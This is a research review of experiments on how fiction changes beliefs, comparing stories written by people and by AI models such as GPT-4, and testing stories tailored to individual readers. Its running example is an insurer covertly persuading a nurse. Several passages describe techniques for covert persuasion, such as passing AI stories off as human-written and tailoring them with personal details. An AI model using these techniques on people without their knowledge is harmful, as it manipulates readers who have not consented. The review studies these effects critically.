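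Comparisons with people who received no message also suggest that effects fade slowly. Rahmani and colleagues report an average effect of 0.27 SD immediately after the story and 0.20 SD in studies that measured it one week to two years later, a difference that could be due to chance. Experiments that measured the same outcome more than once are better evidence, because they don't compare results from different stories and audiences. Some of these experiments found effects after more than a year, but the effect declined in almost all of them.

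A story's effect on beliefs might last partly because people keep returning to the story. Green and Appel describe research on retrospective imaginative involvement, in which readers go on picturing the story world after the end, invent a different ending or talk about the characters with other fans. The nurse might think of Ruth the next time her father doesn't answer the phone. People who are easily absorbed in stories do more of this, but that correlation doesn't show that returning to a story preserves changes of opinion.

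### False facts and the sleeper effect

A story can also leave behind specific claims that have little to do with its plot. A character in Ruth's ward might mention that the public service never sends a carer within three months. The nurse has to take in the sentence to follow the conversation, and she has little reason to check it. Later she may remember the claim but forget where she got it. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) found that people who read short stories used information from them to answer a later general knowledge test. The researchers also found that people could usually identify a story as their source soon afterwards, but were less accurate after a week.

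Knowing a fact beforehand apparently does little to protect readers from errors about it in fiction. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), readers picked up errors from stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly and with the highest confidence. The effect was as strong for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) measured how far such errors change beliefs. In the experiment, 58 people read a 19-page story, adapted for the study, about a student whose family and friends stage his kidnapping. Another 23 read an unrelated story. The characters in the kidnapping story mention 16 facts about the real world, eight stated correctly and eight falsely, for example that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. A second version of the story reversed the two sets, so some readers saw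 the true form of each fact and others saw the false form. Half of the participants rated the statements on a nine-point scale straight after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later.

| | Immediately | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement with the truth after reading a false claim | -0.34 | -0.61 |
| Change after reading a true claim | 0.00 | +0.15 |

The changes are relative to readers of the unrelated story. A third of a point on a nine-point scale means that readers became slightly less sure that exercise is healthy, not that they came to think it harmful. Surprisingly, the change grew over two weeks, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget their reason to doubt a message sooner than they forget the message. Here the reason would be that the claims came from a made-up story.

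The evidence that the effect grew over time is thin. Appel and Richter tested different people at the two times, with 29 readers of the kidnapping story in each group. The gap between the effects of true and false claims grew reliably, from 0.34 to 0.76 points. But the effect of false claims alone grew by about one and a half times the standard error of that change, which could easily happen by chance. They also did not test whether readers had forgotten that the claims came from fiction.

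Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called the sleeper effect notoriously hard to replicate and ran 16 experiments to find out when it occurs. One condition for the effect was that people note the important arguments in the message, which readers of fiction seldom do. In Oschatz and Marker's 14 studies, which include the kidnapping experiment, the persuasive advantage of stories over plain messages did not grow over time on average. It is reasonable to expect belief in a false claim from a story to last two weeks, but not to expect it to get stronger.

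A familiar setting may not protect readers from false claims in a story. In earlier work, students accepted such claims from a story set at another university but not from one set at their own. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, ran three exact replications and found that readers accepted the claims in both settings. The nurse's knowledge of hospital wards may therefore not make her any more sceptical of what Ruth's colleagues say.

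### Whether the word "fiction" protects readers

*Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias?* (Appel, Gabel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which participants expected a fictional story to be far less trustworthy and useful than a true one, by about 1.5 standard deviations on each measure. Yet this expectation seems to have little effect once people start reading, and there is no good evidence that labeling a story as fiction reliably protects readers from its influence. Some experiments have found that readers respond differently to stories labeled as fiction and stories labeled as fact, but others, such as Green and Brock's, found equal absorption and equal influence. Braddock and Dillard describe their own results on the question as mixed.

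A story presented as true may still affect readers' beliefs after they learn it is false. Green and Donahue (2011) argue in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception* that these readers may want to correct their beliefs but be unable to do so.

The label could still matter earlier, when people decide what to read. People generally prefer messages that agree with them (the congeniality bias). Appel and colleagues expected fiction to weaken this bias, because an invented story threatens people's opinions less. They gave 1,326 British and American adults a short summary of a story about a photographer who meets a refugee. In one version the refugee inspires her, and in the other he turns out to be a criminal. The researchers described the story as either invented or journalism, then asked participants how much they would like to read it.

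Labelling the story as fiction rather than journalism did not make people more willing to read the other side. The more participants sympathised with refugees, the more they wanted to read the pro-refugee story (a correlation of 0.46), and the label did not change this bias. It made the story slightly less appealing overall, averaging 4.25 on a seven-point scale against 4.68 for journalism. A second experiment, on religious faith with 1,316 people, showed the same pattern. The samples were large enough to rule out all but a trivial effect of the label on the bias.

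These experiments measured what people said they would like to read, not what they chose, and the summaries told participants which side each story took. If the nurse distrusts insurers, she might well turn down a story that the app described as favourable to insurance, but the app tells her only that Ruth is a ward nurse with an ageing father. Covert persuasion conceals the message, so readers cannot reject the story because of it. Labelling a story as fiction does not have this effect.

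### Stories that changed nothing

Some stories have no detectable effect. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) tested whether a 44-minute episode of *The X-Files* increased belief in conspiracies. The episode features a secret elite, hidden contact with aliens and the murder of inconvenient witnesses. In the first study, the 37 people questioned after watching it did not believe more in conspiracies than the 41 questioned before. A second study with 166 people also found no increase, and the combined data gave strong evidence against one.

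The first study was too small to provide strong evidence by itself. The researchers calculated that it had a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD, which is well above the average for stories. The combined result is stronger evidence. One possible reason for this result is that a belief in secret elites is part of a general view of the world, and stories seem better at changing opinions on a specific issue.

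Nera and colleagues also found that people with a more conspiratorial outlook enjoyed the episode more. In the second study, this was because they found it more plausible and consistent. A survey would therefore show that fans of the programme believe in more conspiracies, even if watching it had not changed their beliefs.

Stories may also be less persuasive on subjects that are already widely debated. Nera and colleagues describe an experiment by Slater and others in which an episode of *Law & Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not change support for it. Slater's group suggested that opinions on gay marriage were hard to change because Americans were already arguing about it so much. Private care insurance is a less heated subject for most people, so their opinions on it might be easier to influence.

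### Field trials of broadcast drama

In a field trial, researchers randomly assign people or whole communities to a programme in something like its normal setting. In one trial in India, described in the appendix to Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis, 64 of 200 villages received an entertaining video that promoted iron-fortified salt. The video increased use of the salt by 5.5 percentage points. This is a modest change, but it is a change in what people did at home, whereas most laboratory studies measure only what participants say they intend to do.

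Another trial involved more than 2,100 students from 43 secondary schools in Tanzania. Researchers encouraged some of them to watch *Ruka Juu*, an 11-week television series built around six entrepreneurs, and others to watch a film broadcast at the same time. The series made its viewers, especially the young women, more interested in business, but it also discouraged investment in schooling. A laboratory questionnaire about entrepreneurship would have missed the effect on schooling, which the researchers found by following up with the students and using administrative records.

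Results from field trials also reflect distraction, competing programmes and people who don't watch. In Rahmani and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was 0.11 SD in field trials (interval -0.08 to 0.30) and 0.32 SD in laboratory experiments. The field and laboratory studies differed in other ways too, but earlier research had found that the same story has stronger effects in laboratory-like conditions. The field figure is probably the better guide to the effect of a story that arrives on a tired nurse's phone after a shift.

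Broadcast drama may have one advantage over a tailored story, because neighbours hear the same programme and can talk about it. Researchers have included this social element in some trials. In Mexico, some listeners heard a radio soap opera against domestic violence as a community broadcast, and others heard it at home on a CD. In Nigeria, some viewers of the television drama *Shuga* could bring friends to the screening, and others also saw clips about the beliefs of people elsewhere who had watched it. The nurse's colleagues won't have read about Ruth, so they can't reinforce the story's message, but they also can't compare notes and notice that the insurance always works.

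## How stories written by AI compare with stories written by people

The averages for films, broadcasts and printed stories come from work by human authors. They are a guide to Ruth's story only if a language model writes about as persuasively as those authors did. That depends on whether AI stories absorb readers, how many objections readers raise to them, and whether they change beliefs. These results can differ, since the nurse could be gripped by Ruth's story and still think care insurance is a waste of money. Most experiments measure enjoyment or absorption, and only a few measure beliefs. Nearly all the experiments use generic stories, so they test the effect of an AI author without any tailoring.

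### Chu and Liu's three experiments

Readers may respond differently to an AI story because of the text, or because they know that a machine wrote it. Researchers can separate the two by randomly varying both the real author and the author named on the label, which makes four groups:

| | Label names a person | Label names AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the story** | True label | False label |
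| **AI wrote the story** | False label | True label |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the text, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the label. If the app doesn't mention who wrote Ruth's story and the nurse assumes a person did, her situation is closest to the bottom-left cell.

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, used this design in three experiments, registering their plans in advance. They took stories that researchers had already used in studies and campaigns, and had ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4, write its own versions from the descriptions and materials of those studies. Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality* gives the results for each experiment:

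| Experiment | Counterarguing against the AI text, compared with the human text | Absorption in the AI text, compared with the human text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower | Similar |
| 2 | Similar | Lower |
| 3 | Lower | Similar |

Labeling a story as AI-written made readers less absorbed in it, led them to raise more objections, and left their beliefs less in agreement with the story, whether a person or an AI had actually written it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports other experiments in which an AI label similarly lowered readers' ratings.

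These results fit poorly with the idea that stories reduce readers' objections mainly by absorbing them. In two experiments, readers raised fewer objections to the AI text even though they were no more absorbed in it. In the other, they were less absorbed but raised no more objections. Chu and Liu suggest that GPT-4's fluent and logically coherent writing made its stories seem true to life. A reader who finds few of the "false notes" that Green and Brock's students circled has less to object to, even if the story leaves her enough attention to look for them.

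A coherent plot can still carry a false claim. A story in which Ruth's colleague gets her carer on Monday can be consistent even if the real insurer takes four months. It is also unclear whether the AI stories avoided criticism of their plots or disagreement with their messages. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes counterarguing as "the experience of picking a story apart", which could mean either. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi also could not separate the two in their study of television drama. If GPT-4 mainly avoided clumsy plotting, its readers may have had fewer complaints about the story but just as many doubts about its message.

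The AI stories did about as well as the human ones on beliefs. According to the university, people generally rated them as equally persuasive. This compares the AI and human versions with each other, so it doesn't show how much either changed readers' beliefs. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that the two are equal, because a study can miss a small gap. The human stories were research and campaign materials, which may be easier to match than a good published short story.

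If AI-written and human-written stories do persuade about equally, a sensible first guess for the effect of a generic AI story is the earlier averages of roughly 0.3 SD compared with no message. Chu and Liu used GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced it with several generations of stronger models. Their results therefore probably understate what a current model can do, particularly in absorbing readers, where GPT-4 was weakest.

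### A hundred students against ChatGPT

*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 stories, whereas Chu and Liu compared only a few. The researchers gave each of 100 German students a different subject, such as "a creative saleswoman", and 50 minutes to write a story of up to 400 words that was as entertaining as possible. In September 2023, they gave ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, the same subjects and instructions but no time limit. GPT-3.5 is older than the model Chu and Liu used.

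The researchers then randomly assigned 380 people to read one story each and did not mention AI until the end of the questionnaire. These readers' responses are therefore closer to the nurse's than the responses of people who see a label first. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Student stories | ChatGPT stories |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
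| Appreciation (for example, finding the text thought-provoking) | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |
| "A professional wrote this" | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| "AI wrote this" | 4.23 | 4.52 |

Stories by psychology and media students absorbed readers slightly more than stories by an older model. The difference was 0.21 SD and only just statistically reliable (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41). Absorption is the measure that matters most to transportation theory, and the stories did not differ reliably on any other measure. Enjoyment did not differ reliably even though more absorbed readers tended to enjoy their story more (a correlation of 0.70), so enjoyment ratings are a poor substitute for a measure of absorption.

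Appel and colleagues looked for the reason in the stories' wording, using a program to count how often each story used certain types of words. Personal pronouns made up 11.4 per cent of the students' words and 8.9 per cent of ChatGPT's. The gap was widest for "I", "me" and "my", which appeared about 11 times in an average student story and less than once in an average ChatGPT story. ChatGPT also used 50 per cent more positive emotion words than the students did, but readers were no more absorbed in stories that had more of them.

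In a mediation analysis, pronouns accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap between the two groups. Nobody assigned pronouns at random, so the analysis can't establish that they caused the difference. A story with many "I"s usually has a narrator who reports what she does and thinks, and readers may be absorbed by that access to her mind rather than by the pronouns themselves. The students also wrote longer stories, averaging about 406 words to ChatGPT's 318, but the analysis did not find that length explained the gap.

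Whichever of these matters, an operator could address it by adding a line to the prompt. Quan and colleagues asked their model for first-person stories, and an insurer could have Ruth tell her own. The weakness that Appel and colleagues found seems to lie in the model's default style, which a persuader has no reason to keep. Chu and Liu similarly suggest in a Down To Earth article that prompts for more varied tones and styles might improve AI storytelling.

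### What later comparisons found

Since then, several comparisons have favoured AI. Appel and colleagues cite an experiment by Raffloer and Green, also from 2025, in which readers enjoyed AI romance and science fiction stories more than ones by graduate students, though the results for appreciation were less consistent.

The largest study, *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. It varied both the real and the stated author, as Chu and Liu had done. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Each ChatGPT story had a theme similar to that of one of the human stories. Sears and Weisberg told some readers that a person had written the story and others that ChatGPT had, regardless of who really had.

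Readers of the ChatGPT stories rated them 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement than readers of the human stories rated theirs, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). But people gave a story higher ratings on both measures when they thought a person had written it. AI stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

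Quan and colleagues presented their AI stories as posts by older adults. Presenting AI stories as human-written is the obvious choice for someone who wants to persuade covertly. An operator who discloses that a model wrote the story loses part of the persuasive advantage.

ChatGPT's stories absorbed readers less than human stories did in the German study, but more in the 2026 study. Newer models may be one reason, but the studies also differ in language, in their human writers and in what the model was given to work from. Appel and colleagues gave ChatGPT and the human writers only a subject, whereas each ChatGPT story in the 2026 study shared its theme with a finished human story.

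The 2026 study compared only three pairs of stories, so one dull human story or one unusually good AI story could change the average result. Recruiting more readers wouldn't fix this, because they would all read the same six texts. The result is therefore strong evidence that readers preferred those three AI stories, but weaker evidence that they prefer AI stories in general. The German study covers enough stories to support a general claim, but only about a model from 2023.

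Students and graduate students are not professionals, and a test against good professional writers would be harder. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes one that fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran on his blog. He posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words, some by AI and the others by award-winning authors, and asked visitors to rate each one and guess its origin. They could not reliably tell which were which, and they preferred the AI stories. This was an informal quiz with very few stories, and its readers chose to take part. Plot inconsistencies are also less likely in a page or so than in a longer work, so none of these experiments shows how AI would do over a whole novel. That matters less for tailored fiction than for literature at large, since an app that sends the nurse something to read after her shift needs only a page or two.

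Explanations for why readers might prefer the AI versions are still speculative. Holloway writes in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that most of them assume many readers prefer clarity and simplicity to complexity and nuance. If that assumption is right, the preference would help a persuader, because a simple plot leaves little doubt about its lesson.

### Whether readers can tell

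Sears and Weisberg also tested whether people could recognise the AI stories. In two further studies, 905 adults read a human story and a ChatGPT story and guessed the source of each. They did no better than chance. According to The Star, only four in ten correctly identified the chatbot's stories, below the 50% expected by guessing. One explanation is that people tend to answer "human" when a story seems good.

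Weisberg thinks people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing takes emotional understanding and lived experience. Chu and Liu had suggested that AI might tell weaker stories because it lacks lived experience. The ratings in the 2026 study suggest that a model does not need such experience for stories of this length.

People who described themselves as experts on AI were better at guessing whether a person or an AI had written a story, but self-described experts on fiction were not. Appel and colleagues found something similar among their German readers. Those who had used chatbots heavily in the past year were more inclined to attribute the ChatGPT stories than the student stories to AI, while light users saw no difference. So a lifetime of reading novels probably won't help the nurse tell who wrote Ruth's story, but using a chatbot every day might.

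Recognizing AI-written stories is also easier in these tests than in ordinary life, because the researchers ask readers who wrote them. The nurse has no particular reason to wonder who wrote a story in a reading app. If she did, she might be less absorbed by it. In the German study, people who suspected AI had been slightly less absorbed (a correlation of -0.18). But they reported their absorption before the researchers mentioned AI, so dull stories may have made them suspect AI, rather than the suspicion making them less absorbed.

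### Five civic stories and a change of attitude

Sears and Weisberg measured ratings and guesses, and Appel and colleagues measured the reading experience, so neither study shows whether readers came to believe anything new. Chu and Liu's experiments and the As-If Machine studies did measure opinions, but participants in the As-If Machine studies wrote much of the text themselves, so those results don't isolate the model's skill as a storyteller.

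*Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?* reports a study in which 321 American college students listened to five AI-generated stories about civic life. The stories were designed to reduce affective polarisation, which means dislike of people who support the other political side. Afterwards, the students had more favourable attitudes towards those people. The researchers randomly assigned some students to versions with extra descriptive and emotive language, but these students' attitudes improved no more than those of the control group.

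The control group heard the stories without the added language, so the experiment is a fair test of only that language. Because both groups heard stories, comparing them can't show what effect the stories had. The overall improvement is only a before-and-after change, so something other than the stories may have caused it. The experiment would have needed a group that heard unrelated stories to rule that out, and a group that heard human-written stories with the same aim to compare AI with human authors.

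The study could have missed a small effect of the extra emotive language. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, which gives a simple comparison of two groups an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 SD. Still, the result agrees with the German one, where stories with more positive emotion words were no more absorbing. Asking a model for more emotive prose may be a poor way to make a story more persuasive.

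Students who felt a stronger emotional identification with characters from the other political side showed a larger fall in dislike and stereotyping. Identification with characters from their own side was not linked to such a fall. This is another mediation analysis, so students who were more ready to soften their attitudes may simply have found the other side's characters easier to identify with.

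Experiments that compare versions of a story will become more common, because a model can produce two versions that differ in only one respect. In an article in the Macau Daily Times, Chu and Liu point out that AI lets researchers test storytelling techniques with a degree of control that human writers can't offer. A company could run the same experiments on its customers and measure the effect on sales.

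### When the model knows the reader's own story

The quality of AI writing may matter less than the material the model is given. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* measured how much empathy people felt for the stories they read. When both stories came from existing collections, people felt 0.24 SD less empathy for ChatGPT's stories than for the human ones. But when ChatGPT wrote a new story based on one the participant had told, they felt 0.47 SD more empathy for it than for an existing human story. This advantage was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers revealed who had written each story.

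The second comparison changes both the author and the fit to the reader, so it alone can't separate their effects. In the first comparison, AI authorship without the participant's own story lowered empathy, so the advantage more likely came from basing the story on the participant's experience than from having ChatGPT write it. Readers can empathize without agreeing, however, and the study did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

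## What fitting a story to one reader adds

Readers seem to empathize more with a story drawn from their own experience than with a stranger's story. But the insurer wants the reader to sign, and it could more cheaply send the same well-made story to every customer with an ageing parent. Making the heroine a ward nurse whose father lives alone helps the insurer only if those details change this reader's mind more than the common version would.

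### How personal details could help or backfire

A heroine who shares the nurse's job and worry should be easy to identify with. Ruth can also serve as a model, because if she can arrange a policy between night shifts, the nurse can too. Familiar places take less effort to picture, and a worry the reader already has creates tension from the first line. A reader who connects new information with herself, which psychologists call self-reference, also brings in her own memories, and these may support the plot's lesson.

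Several of these routes make an event feel psychologically close. An event feels distant if it is far in the future, happens far away, happens to strangers or seems unlikely. A tailored story can reduce all four kinds of distance at once by setting the broken hip next month, in the nurse's town, in a family like hers, after two falls that really happened.

Each detail can also make the story less persuasive. If the nurse finds one false or hard to believe in the plot, she has something to object to. A detail that is too accurate may make her wonder how the app knows about her father's second fall, especially if she never typed it in. Researchers who profiled Reddit users have shown that software can infer a good deal from what people write in public. The story's relevance could also work against the insurer if it makes the nurse weigh the story as carefully as the elaboration likelihood model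 predicts she would weigh a leaflet.

To isolate the effect of tailoring, a study can compare a tailored story with a generic one that has the same plot and writer. Even then, the tailored story may do better only because it has more concrete detail, which can help any story. A stricter control would be a story tailored to someone else, so that a nurse, for example, reads a story written for a retired bus driver. None of the story experiments below has that control, and only two compare versions of the same text.

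### The As-If Machine

The As-If Machine produced the most encouraging results for a would-be persuader. Ashkinaze and colleagues built it from four agents, each a separately instructed use of a language model. Three of them, the Initializer, the Predictor and the Storyteller, prepare the opening, the effects and the hidden plot before the participant starts writing. The fourth, the Autocompleter, offers a few words whenever the participant pauses.

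The form for the satellite story asked for only six answers: which state the participant lived in, what kind of place it was, which everyday service they relied on most, how much cash they would have if cards stopped working, whom they would most want to reach, and about what. The instructions to the agents had a slot for each answer. In the story, the service fails first, then the cash becomes a problem, and calls to the chosen person don't get through. The story had to end with nothing repaired. In the science experiment, the model had to name the type of specialist that matched the participant's greatest health concern and have the worsening symptoms disrupt their usual Friday afternoon.

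Early users objected when the system finished a sentence such as "I was..." with a feeling they didn't have. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore barred the Autocompleter from describing thoughts or emotions, and participants supplied those themselves.

The table shows how far the treatment group exceeded each control group, in SD.

| Outcome | Against readers of the expert story | Against writers on an unrelated subject |
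|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not reliable) |
| Policy attitudes, satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Closeness rose mostly because fewer participants felt that the issue had very little to do with their own lives.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes moved so much more on satellites because people had more settled opinions on science funding. News outlets had mentioned science funding about 30 times as often as satellites over two years. In the control groups, political ideology explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science funding and only 0.7 per cent for satellites. The results by familiarity also support this explanation. Among people who knew little about science funding, support was 0.32 SD higher in the treatment group than among the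 expert story's readers, but there was no difference among people who knew more.

The researchers did not vary how settled anyone's opinion was, so this remains a hypothesis. The expert story on science also moved readers more than the one on satellites, which the researchers estimate could account for about a fifth of the gap between the two results in the first column. If they are right about settled opinions, a nurse who has never compared care policies is easier to persuade than one who has already rejected two.

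Participants' complaints show how tailoring can fail. In the satellite experiment, 37 per cent of the substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science experiment, the 14-month wait for a specialist was among the most common reasons people gave both for finding the story effective and for finding it ineffective. The precise figure helped some people picture the problem, but others rejected it. Some participants focused so much on their own predicament that they lost sight of science funding as a public question. The insurer might have the same trouble if the nurse finished the story thinking about her father and forgot the policy.

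Readers complained about plausibility more often in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed most. Implausible details evidently did not stop the story from changing attitudes on average, although they may have weakened its effect on the readers who complained.

### Closeness without extra absorption

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked whether the As-If Machine changed attitudes by making the risk feel close or by absorbing people in the story. They combined both experiments and compared the treatment group with readers of the expert stories, 1,265 people in all. The treatment group scored 0.37 SD higher on closeness. Each SD of closeness went with 0.61 SD more transportation and, separately, with attitudes 0.42 SD more supportive. Each SD of transportation went with attitudes 0.21 SD more supportive. Once the analysis took closeness into account, the treatment group was only 0.01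 SD more transported than the readers. Multiplying along each path gives its share of the effect:

| Path from the As-If Machine to attitudes | Calculation from rounded figures | Reported effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Through closeness alone | 0.37 × 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Through closeness, then transportation | 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Through transportation alone | 0.01 × 0.21 | 0.00 |

Together the paths make up 59 per cent of the effect on attitudes. More absorbed people held more supportive attitudes, but the As-If Machine made people more absorbed only to the extent that it made the risk feel close. Transportation alone therefore does not easily explain how tailored stories persuade. Tailoring may persuade partly by making a risk seem to be the reader's own problem, and a moderately gripping story might do that as well as a very gripping one.

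Participants reported their closeness, transportation and attitudes in one sitting, so the mediation analysis has the usual weakness of assuming which came first. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this assumption by running the analysis in both orders. Adjusting for closeness cut the As-If Machine's effect on transportation from 0.23 SD to 0.01, while adjusting for transportation cut its effect on closeness only from 0.37 SD to 0.26. These results are consistent with closeness coming before transportation but don't prove it.

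Some of the questions also overlap. Participants answered one closeness question about whether satellite cybersecurity felt relevant to their lives, and one attitude question about how important it was to them personally. People would tend to answer the two alike even if closeness had no influence on their politics. The overlap is smaller for the questions about public spending and voting, which also showed large effects.

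The science experiment gives another reason for caution. Compared with writing on an unrelated subject, the task had a total effect of 0.10 SD, but the estimated effect through closeness was 0.33 SD, which leaves -0.23 SD for everything else. Either something else about the task lowered support for science funding, or the correlation between closeness and attitudes overstates the effect of closeness.

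### Why the As-If Machine does not isolate tailoring

Comparing the treatment group with readers of the expert stories can't isolate the effect of tailoring, because those readers had a different plot and no writing task. The group that wrote on an unrelated subject used the same software as the treatment group, but its members also gave personal information first, and the system wrote them a tailored opening. Since both groups got tailoring, the difference between them measures the effect of the subject.

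Ashkinaze and colleagues had no comparison group that used the same tool on the same subject without giving personal details. They acknowledge that they tested personalisation, the opening and the co-writing together, without isolating the effect of each. The co-writing could matter a great deal, since someone who spends seven minutes describing how she would cope without cash is producing her own reasons to worry. The insurer can't assume that an effect of 0.54 SD would carry over to a story the nurse only reads.

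Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that their tool probably poses less risk of misuse than AI text that people merely read, because participants write the story themselves and can refuse every suggestion. They add that whoever runs the system chooses the scenario and how strongly the agents steer, so active involvement "reduces the risk of manipulation but does not remove it". Their data give some reason to doubt that feeling in control protects people, since neither participants' sense of control nor the amount of AI text they accepted was related to their attitudes. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a writing assistant with a hidden slant shifted its users' opinions.

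### Letters from a future child

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) came much closer to isolating the effect of tailoring. They showed American parents of children aged 15 or under two versions of 2050, one in which the public had backed a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. The control group got each future as a factual report of 20 bullet points. A second group got letters that GPT-4 had written from "A Voice from the Future". Parents in the third group entered their child's name, age, gender and location, chose a picture to represent the child, and got letters written as if by that child as an adult.

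Afterwards the parents rated their empathy with people living in 2050 and their support for the policies. They also decided whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

| | Factual report | Generic letters | Letters from own child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents in the analysis | 659 | 515 | 480 |
| Empathy (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| Support for the policies (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
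| Gave the bonus away | 46% | 50% | 51% |

Both kinds of letter raised empathy by about 0.4 SD. Neither had a detectable effect on policy support or donations, and the child's letters did no better than the stranger's on any of the three measures. The averages and their spread imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly -0.15 to 0.10 SD for tailoring's effect on policy support. If the two groups of letter readers were comparable, the interval rules out all but a small benefit.

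But the child's letter was barely tailored to the parent. In both hopeful letters, the writer looks out of an apartment window at vertical gardens and solar panels, and goes hiking in a former dustbowl now full of butterflies. The child's version adds a name, an age, a city and the word "dad", and replaces community gatherings under the new trees with the child's wedding. It does not mention the parent's work, home or worries. This is close to printing a child's name into the fixed text of a children's book, and it may be weak evidence about a story like Ruth's, whose plot depends on the nurse's circumstances.

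The subject may also have made a change in attitudes unlikely, because climate change is a familiar political issue and average support in the control group was already 5.78 out of 7. If attitudes change when an issue feels closer, another possible reason is that the letters did not make climate change feel closer. Parents who read them were no less likely than the control group to think that it would mostly affect strangers, and no more certain about its effects.

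Powdthavee and colleagues found one way the letters may have backfired. Letter readers thought the good future was less likely than report readers did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative. Perhaps a vivid paradise looks like wishful thinking when it appears next to a vivid disaster. That explanation would also apply to Ruth's story, which sets a colleague's happy ending beside a family in trouble.

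As in the science experiment, empathy appeared to increase support while something else reduced it. After adjustment for empathy, distance and vividness, letter readers supported the policies 0.31 points less than report readers did. Doubts about the good future could explain this gap. Alternatively, kinder people may both feel more empathy and support more climate policy, in which case raising empathy would not increase support for the policies.

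### Who finished reading the letters

Powdthavee and colleagues recruited 3,000 parents, and 2,422 passed the checks for attention and data quality. As planned, the researchers analysed only the 1,654 who had opened both futures. If each group began with a third of the 2,422, about 82 per cent of the report group stayed in the analysis, against 64 per cent of the parents given a stranger's letters and 59 per cent of those given their own child's.

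Parents chose whether to open the second future after they had been randomly assigned, so the remaining groups may differ in ways unrelated to the letters' effect. Climate sceptics may have given up more readily on a long letter than on a list of bullet points. That would leave more climate supporters in the letter groups and make the letters look more effective than they were, which would strengthen the finding of no benefit. Or parents convinced by the first letter may have felt no need for a second, and losing them would hide a real effect.

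The remaining groups were similar in politics, income and education, which is somewhat reassuring. An intention-to-treat analysis would be a better check because it keeps the benefit of random assignment by comparing everyone by assigned group, whatever they read. Powdthavee and colleagues do not report one for the 2,422. The problem is less serious when comparing the two kinds of letter, because those groups probably lost similar shares of their members. Assuming again that the groups started equal, parents were no more likely to keep reading a letter from their own child than one from a stranger.

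### Health stories for older adults

Deeper tailoring makes stories feel more relevant. In a study by Quan and colleagues, 31 older adults read health stories and rated the tailored ones 0.58 points higher for relevance and 0.40 points higher for relatability on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of empathy, understanding and authenticity did not differ reliably. When asked to pick one of four stories, 26 chose a tailored one as the most relevant. Only 19 chose a tailored one as the most authentic, a number that could easily be due to chance.

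Part of the gain may come from the choice of topic. The two fixed stories were both about eating habits, so a reader who wanted to walk more was comparing a story about exercise with one about diet. A library of ready-made stories on ten common habits might have done nearly as well. But readers also cared about details within a topic. One preferred a story in which the narrator pumps up his bicycle tyres to one in which he only checks them, and called checking them "too small of a step for me". Several readers noticed that the stories were alike, and one called them "formulaic", which is a risk for any app that sends a new story every evening.

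A character who roughly resembles the reader may not be enough to make a story feel relevant. In *Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults*, Baskar, Kaelin and colleagues (2026) asked 55 people aged 66 to 83 to choose which of five fictional characters was most like them, then read eight stories a model had written for that character. Readers generally thought the character resembled them, but they rated the stories' relevance at an average of 2.62 out of 5, and 30 said they would not use such a feature. No group read generic stories, so we don't know whether the partial fit helped.

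Baskar and colleagues also asked readers after each story what they had gained from it. Some stories were meant to persuade readers to change their habits by giving reasons to do so. Readers recognised that aim in only 23 of 110 assessments. This suggests that people can easily miss the purpose of a tailored story even when a questionnaire prompts them to look for one. But readers may also miss the purpose because a story is unpersuasive. The researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

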